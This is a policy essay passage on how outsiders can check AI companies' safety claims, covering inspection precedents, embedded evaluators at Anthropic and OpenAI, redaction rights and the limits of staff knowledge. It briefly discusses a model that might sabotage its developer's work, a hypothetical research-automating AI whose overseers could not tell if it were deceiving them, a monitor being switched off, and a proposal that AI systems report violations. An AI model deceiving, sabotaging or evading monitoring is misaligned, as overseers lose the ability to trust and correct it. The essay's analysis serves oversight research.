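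The Convention also lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No country has ever used this right, perhaps because routine inspections and diplomacy have been enough, or because governments are reluctant to make such a serious accusation. The precedent shows that countries will accept strong inspection rights on paper, but it shows little about how those rights would work in a dispute.

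Interviews may matter more for AI research than for chemicals because AI research can leave fewer physical traces. Scher cites an estimate that researchers used the computing power of fewer than eight advanced AI chips to develop around half of the new techniques in two well-known models. Inspectors could not find every set of chips that small. People with the skills for this research are easier to identify, since they probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

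### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, can ask questions as they arise instead of saving them for a formal interview. The nearest precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants full time since 1978. Wasil and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI, in which government auditors attend meetings and regularly interview staff.

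AI companies have so far arranged outside reviews with private organisations. Outside testers used to work mainly with the models themselves. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some of them early versions of its models to assess before release. METR then began to see more of what the companies wrote internally. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

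In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

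A right to redact is reasonable in principle, because a report could reveal a security weakness or a valuable research method, but readers may not know whether the company removed something embarrassing instead. METR partly addressed this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they don't have to rely on the company's judgement alone.

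Unlike nuclear inspectors, these evaluators need the company's permission. A company can decline to renew an agreement, and METR acknowledged this pressure after the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission's rules take account of this problem. When it appoints independent experts, it must consider any contract they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation with embedded staff might therefore be a poor choice to evaluate the company for the Commission, even if it knows the company best.

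A permanent outsider could also make employees more guarded with one another. Orrick says the Commission places great weight on draft documents in competition cases because it believes they can reveal a company's "true intentions". A company that knows this may tell its staff to stop writing candid drafts, and leaks create the same risk. Engineers need to be able to suggest that a model is dangerous, even if they turn out to be wrong. Evaluators could avoid quoting individuals' early doubts unless those doubts matter to a finding, and could make clear that a recorded disagreement counts in a company's favour.

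### What AI staff don't know

Even an honest engineer may be unable to answer the most important questions about a model. Developers train large models on data instead of writing rules for their behaviour, so an engineer can describe how the training worked without knowing why the model did something. There may be nobody who knows, whereas with Boeing's MCAS the relevant facts were known but scattered among several people.

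Wasil and colleagues describe an extreme version in one of their scenarios. A company uses an AI system to automate much of its research, and the system suggests ways to make itself more secure and easier to understand. The ideas look good, but the scientists don't always understand why they should work and can't reliably check them. The system generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but its evaluators don't think they could tell if it were lying.

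If an inspector asked those scientists whether the system was safe, a sincere "yes" might be very weak evidence that it was. They would be almost as likely to say "yes" if the system were deceiving them as if it were not, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Asking several of them would add little, because they would all be relying on the same behaviour and the same tests.

Staff members' knowledge of their own work would still be useful. An engineer can say which tests the team ran, which results it could not explain, how long people spend reviewing code written by AI, and whether anyone has switched off a monitor. Inspectors can check many of these answers against records. "We don't know why it did that" is far more informative than "I don't recall", because it identifies something that needs testing.

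Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them, as human whistleblowers might. They note that people could remove this behaviour, but anyone who helped remove it would be another potential whistleblower. A report from an AI system would also need corroboration, as did the analysis by an OpenAI model that METR used after the Hugging Face breach.
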